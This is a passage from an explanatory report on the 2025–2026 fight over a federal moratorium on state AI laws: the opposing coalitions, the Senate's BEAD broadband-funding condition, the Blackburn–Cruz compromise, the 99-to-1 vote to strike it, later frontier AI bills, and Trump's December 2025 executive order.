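On June 3, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent their own letter. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. They wrote that the clause would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states", and that long federal inaction on privacy and social media gave them little reason to wait for Congress. Advocacy groups were partly responsible for the nearly even party split. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* (2025) lists Encode, Common Sense and Mothers Against Media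 Addiction among the organizers. Even so, the 130 Republicans signed while their party's leaders in Washington were trying to pass the bill.

The governors' letter was probably harder for Senate Republicans to dismiss. Its signers, 17 of the country's 27 Republican governors, praised the rest of the bill and shared Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The governors of Texas and Florida did not sign. The signers complained that Congress was "burying" the clause in a budget bill "without a thoughtful public debate". They listed laws they wanted to keep, such as Arkansas's protections against unauthorized use of a person's likeness and Utah's rule that companies disclose when people are dealing with AI. A governor could favor light regulation and still want the state to decide, as Greg Gianforte of Montana apparently did. He signed although his state had just passed a law to protect access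 to computing.

Another Republican, the Wisconsin legislator Dan Knodl, put the point more bluntly. "They shouldn't put handcuffs on the laboratories that the states are," he told Pluribus News (*GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*), alluding to the old idea that states can test policies before the whole country adopts them.

Two members of Congress raised objections that a better-drafted exception could not have met. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House bill, which passed by a single vote, then said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no because it violated states' rights. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also cited federalism, along with the threat to jobs and his distrust of large technology companies.

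Child-safety and artists' groups had more specific fears. Child-safety groups worried about sexualized chatbots, deepfake nude images and feeds that push harmful videos to children. Musicians wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a concern that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee raised in her negotiations with Cruz. In principle, Congress could have satisfied both groups by exempting the laws they cared about.

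The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the moratorium, though it also opposes some state AI bills. Hayley Tsukayama wrote on the foundation's blog that many state AI bills struggle to balance innovation and free speech against consumer protection. But she argued that stopping the states from acting at all "puts a heavy thumb on the scale in favor ...".

People worried about the most advanced systems objected most to the moratorium's length. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in the New York Times in June 2025 that AI was changing far too fast for a freeze that long, and proposed a federal transparency standard for developers instead. In *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*, Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen ridiculed the idea of a ten-year break from regulating a technology "that is getting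 more powerful by the day".

This part of the coalition was the most open to a deal. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said there was room to debate preempting "a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Many state officials would have opposed even that deal, but they agreed with Carson in June 2025 because the House text included no framework.

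Opponents also claimed public support, with less evidence. In November 2025, a letter from House members led by Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, cited a Gallup finding that 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety. People who want rules may not mind whether they come from Congress or their state, so the finding is weak evidence of how the public viewed the moratorium.

### What Congress did next

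After the Senate's vote in July 2025, states could still regulate AI and Congress could still pass a national law. House Republican leaders first tried again to block state laws, and in November they considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump had not been prominent in the summer's debate over the moratorium, but this time he publicly asked for the provision.

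Much of the earlier opposition returned. Hawley, Greene and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas spoke out against the plan, according to a news report that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. On November 25, 36 attorneys general urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill, as quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). They warned of "disastrous consequences" if Congress rushed to block state laws with no national standards in place. The National Association of Attorneys General lists signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Insurance Journal's count of 35 states includes the territories. The signers included the Republican attorneys general of Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

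The defense bill Congress passed in December included provisions on military AI, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports, but not the ban on state laws. By then Trump had turned to an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states over their AI laws and singled out Colorado's. Polis still wanted a national framework, but he told Axios he was encouraged that Colorado could get its law right in 2026 (*Colorado bucks Trump's AI order*, 2025).

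The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan was the first serious attempt at the trade Carson had described. It offered federal rules for developers in exchange for three years of narrower preemption. The draft split the old coalition less than one might expect. Within two weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states had asked Congress to reject the preemption clause, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

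Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs. In early December 2026, seventeen months after the Senate vote, there was still no federal law on frontier AI (the most advanced models).

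This record counts against the idea that Congress mainly needed time. Congress had time and still did not pass a law, even though state laws gave companies a reason to seek one. Thierer himself doubted in April 2025 that Congress could agree on a framework. A supporter could reply that a moratorium would have made a deal easier by settling the fight over preemption in advance. That is possible, but if the deal had still failed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been unenforceable, with no federal rules to replace them.

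The bills have changed considerably. Bullock dates the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began to take AI's security risks more seriously. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

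As of December 4, the three main frontier AI bills would all leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One is a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original version, has not formally joined the revised one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

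The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Until then, state laws would remain the main binding rules written specifically for frontier developers.

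## The Senate version tied to broadband money, and its defeat by 99 to 1

The Senate version used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program to pressure the states. Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law and gave it about $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. It makes grants to 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). The states and territories then pay companies to build the networks.

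In June 2025 this money was committed but mostly unspent. NTIA had announced six months earlier that it had obligated all of it, meaning it had formally promised each state a share. But states still needed federal approval before they could spend it on construction. On June 6 the Commerce Department changed the program's rules, which forced states to run another round of bidding. They had already waited more than three years for their grants and had a lot to lose from a new condition.

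### From a ban to a grant condition

Cruz released his first text on June 5. An aide to his committee told reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. The draft, which appears in full in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD grants on AI infrastructure as well as broadband.

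Subsection (p) would have stopped the Commerce Department from committing BEAD money to any state that did not comply with subsection (q), which contained the ten-year moratorium. Another clause would have let the department withdraw grants it had already awarded to a state that broke the moratorium.

The exceptions in (q) followed the House text closely, including the troublesome "and" that joined the three conditions. Cruz's draft no longer required a generally applicable law to treat AI the same way as comparable systems, which helped the states, but it dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a 2025 report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, gives the example of a Utah law that extended the state's definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Utah could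 have enforced its criminal penalties under the House text, but perhaps not under Cruz's.

A state that refused all the money would still have lost the power to enforce its AI laws, because subsection (q) did not mention funding. Many people thought the moratorium was optional for such states, a mistake the same think tank corrected in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*. Without a funding condition, the draft was almost as exposed to a Byrd rule objection as the House text. Bobby Kogan, the think tank's budget expert, thought that even a real funding condition would probably fail.

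Cruz then revised his text so that the ban applied only to states that accepted new BEAD money after the bill became law, and he called the ban a "temporary pause". Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reports that Senate Democrats announced on Saturday, June 21, that the parliamentarian had cleared it. Kogan's prediction had been wrong, and opponents now needed a majority to remove the pause from the bill.

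The parliamentarian reopened the review within days, after Democrats and outside analysts questioned how much money the condition would affect. On June 27 Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian had found the provision compliant "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million". Reports differed on whether the text had to change. According to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, it now had to state plainly that the condition did not cover the older $42 billion. Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication, reported that the parliamentarian had affirmed the existing text.

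### How much a state could lose

Cruz's committee had published the revised text on June 25 and said the pause would bind a state "if-and only if" it chose to take a share of the $500 million. Cruz's office said the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that the text still held $42 billion "hostage".

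The dispute was mainly about the deobligation clause. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion. It amended BEAD's general rules on withdrawing grants and let the department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state without specifying which funds.

A state with a $1 billion BEAD award might accept $10 million of the new money and then enforce an AI law. It would risk losing $10 million if only the new money were at stake, but $1.01 billion if Bullock and Arnold are right. The $10 million is realistic because the revised text set aside $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating bulk purchases, and an even split of the rest among 56 states and territories would give each about $8.5 million.

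Bullock and Arnold had the better reading. The June 29 version, printed in full in *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn), applied the clause to a state only "if obligated any funds" from the new $500 million. That limited which states the department could punish, but not how much it could take from them, because the text kept the words "grant funds awarded". *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that by June 30 Cruz's office was itself saying that a state could lose BEAD funding only if it had taken the extra money. Still, "unambiguously" was too strong. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a June 26 memo by Arnold and Bullock (2025), described their reading as the most likely outcome in court but "not 100% certain".

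Bullock and Arnold thought the pause could also be imposed on states that declined the new money. The Commerce Department could withdraw a state's old grant for poor performance or wasteful spending, terms it would define itself, and then require the state to accept the pause to get the money back. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios (2025) that this power was the most important part of the new text.

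The June 29 version seems to have ruled that out, since it attached the pause only to the new appropriation. Cantwell then raised the possibility that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could refuse to do so unless the state took some of the $500 million. She was speculating about how Lutnick would behave, and Cruz's office said her staff were "still wrong". But the text did not explicitly protect a state that declined the money, and Lutnick had posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI".

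California would have had little reason to give up its AI laws for $10 million or even several times as much, so a truly voluntary pause would mostly have bound states with few AI laws to suspend. To stop the laws that worried the industry, the pause had to threaten the older broadband grants, but Cruz was assuring other senators that it did not.

Bullock and Arnold also thought that companies could probably enforce the pause in court. The text prohibited states from enforcing their AI laws and did not make the loss of money the only remedy. Courts have let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, as in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). An AI company that expected a state to sue it could have asked a federal court to declare the state's law unenforceable. If the state sued first, the company could have used the pause as a defense. A court might then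 have blocked the law of a state that took $10 million, even if the Commerce Department took no action.

That created a second Byrd rule problem, which Arnold and Bullock's memo describes. A condition on spending has to be a necessary term of the grant. A state's promise not to enforce AI laws could qualify, but it is much harder to argue that a right for companies outside the grant does. Cruz could have fixed this, and also settled the argument about the older grants, with a sentence making loss of the new money the only penalty, but the June 29 text did not include one.

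Some supporters of a moratorium disliked the link to broadband money. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that favors light regulation, called a pause on state AI laws "a welcome policy change". But in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025), Stout objected that states and providers had already worked for this money, that broadband and AI law were unrelated, and that Congress would set a bad precedent. Stout conceded that the link might be "the least-harmful option" under the Senate's rules.

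### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the moratorium, only four Republicans would need to join them. Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already said they opposed it. Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, whose main concerns were children and Tennessee's musicians, and on Sunday, June 29, they agreed on an amendment.

The amendment cut the pause from ten years to five. It also listed kinds of state law that could count as generally applicable and so remain enforceable, namely laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It fixed the House's wording, which had joined the first two conditions for exemption with "and". A law now had to meet only one of them (that it promotes AI, or that it places no special requirement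 on AI), along with the rule on fees.

The listed laws were protected only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The text did not define such a burden. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* viewed the amendment favorably, as only naming some of the general laws that the pause already exempted.

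Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary published the same night, thought the limit would probably defeat the purpose. Nearly all of the burden of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the voice-protection law, falls on AI companies, so a company could argue that it is disproportionate almost by definition. Tennessee might answer that the limit applied only to the last item on the list, common law. But a comma separated the limit from the whole list, and common law is the item least likely to burden AI in particular. A court might have sided with Tennessee, but the state would still have had to win a lawsuit to keep a law that Blackburn had negotiated to protect.

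Cantwell attacked the same words in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. She argued that because social media feeds run on automated decision systems, companies such as Meta and TikTok could call a child-safety law an undue burden on their algorithms. She also said that states and parents would have to prove that a law imposed no such burden, though the amendment did not specify who had to prove what. Her other example was robocalls. Arkansas has banned automated dialing for telemarketing since 1981, and a court might not consider such a law generally applicable because it treats machines differently from human callers.

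Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday, June 30, about a day after making it. The burden clause had drawn quick criticism, and she said afterwards that there were "problems with the language". In her statement on withdrawing, she also said that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

Cruz blamed outside pressure. According to AP's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* (2025), he said that President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. His list of the moratorium's enemies included China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but not the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed it.

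### The vote on July 1

Blackburn's new amendment, number 2814, had one operative line: "Strike section 40012." She offered it with Cantwell, and the Congressional Record (2025) lists three more cosponsors: Democrats Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Andy Kim of New Jersey, and Republican Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, also names Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, among the senators behind it.

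The Senate reached the amendment to remove the moratorium during an all-night series of votes. According to the log in Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m. and voting began five minutes later. At 4:24 the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. Tillis also opposed the whole bill, breaking with his party's leaders, when it passed at noon by 51 to 50.

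Cruz formally proposed the compromise and then withdrew it (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). He then suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no count and no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote (Axios, 2025). Cruz, who wrote the pause, joined Blackburn among the 99 senators who voted to strike it.

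The 99 votes are therefore a poor measure of how many senators disliked the idea of a moratorium. Once Blackburn had left the deal, five Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium or joined the effort to strike it: Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson, Murkowski and Collins. With a united Democratic caucus, that made 52 votes. Some of the other 48 Republicans may also have opposed it, but even those who didn't had a reason to vote against it, because they could not save it and a vote to keep it would have put them on record against many of their own governors.

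The result would have been much closer if the deal had held. Cruz's claim that it would have "passed easily" is doubtful, because Hawley, Johnson, Murkowski and Collins would have been just enough to remove the pause without Blackburn, though the compromise might have won over one of them. Jim Steyer of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, said that only hours before the vote it had looked as if it might survive.

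The Center for American Progress also warned against reading the vote as a near-unanimous rejection of preemption. It attributed the defeat to the way Cruz had to write the provision to fit the reconciliation rules. That explains much, including the fight over broadband money, but not Hawley's objection to displacing state law at all or Blackburn's demand that Congress pass its own protections first.

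Brett Guthrie, whose House committee had written the original moratorium, promised to keep working to preempt state AI laws. The House passed the Senate's bill on July 3 without the AI provision.

### The condition returns by executive order

In December 2025, after House leaders failed to put preemption into the defense bill, Trump revived the broadband condition without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 (White House, 2025), he told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered "onerous" and to declare states with such laws ineligible for part of their BEAD money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". He also told other agencies to review their discretionary grants.

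The money in question was the amount left after paying for construction, about $21 billion, or 42 times the $500 million in Cruz's bill. The Commerce Department had made states rebid their projects in 2025, and cheaper satellite service replaced some of the planned fiber. According to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026), the states spent that fall asking to use the leftover money for other broadband purposes. Thus most of the older grants, which Cruz had said in June were safe, were either going to network builders or, by December, being used as leverage over state AI laws.

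The order's legal basis is weaker than Cruz's would have been. Congress can, within limits, attach conditions to the money it grants, but an agency needs authority from Congress to do so. The order relied on existing parts of the BEAD statute that govern how NTIA approves plans and how states may use the money. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, the implicit theory is that NTIA may consider a state's AI policy when deciding whether a proposed use of the money is in the public interest. Cruz's bill would have amended the statute to add an AI condition, and much of the bill was unnecessary if NTIA already had that power. Courts are wary of drawing conclusions from failed bills, but this history does not help the administration's case.

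The funding condition also raises constitutional doubts, because such a condition must have some relation to the grant program's purpose and must not coerce the states. An expert quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* thought the most interesting question would be how NTIA explained the connection between AI laws and broadband. The order told NTIA to describe how differing state AI laws threaten BEAD networks and the growth of applications that depend on them. The connection is weak, since a rule on AI in hiring, for example, has no obvious effect on whether a rural county gets fiber.

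NTIA had 90 days, until March 2026, to issue its notice. Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reported in the first half of the year that states were still waiting for rules on the $21 billion. Members of Congress then wrote to the administration asking how states could use the remaining money and requesting an answer by June 16, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'*. New York enacted the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, despite the threat. The missing rules held up money for states in general, including those without AI laws that the administration disliked.
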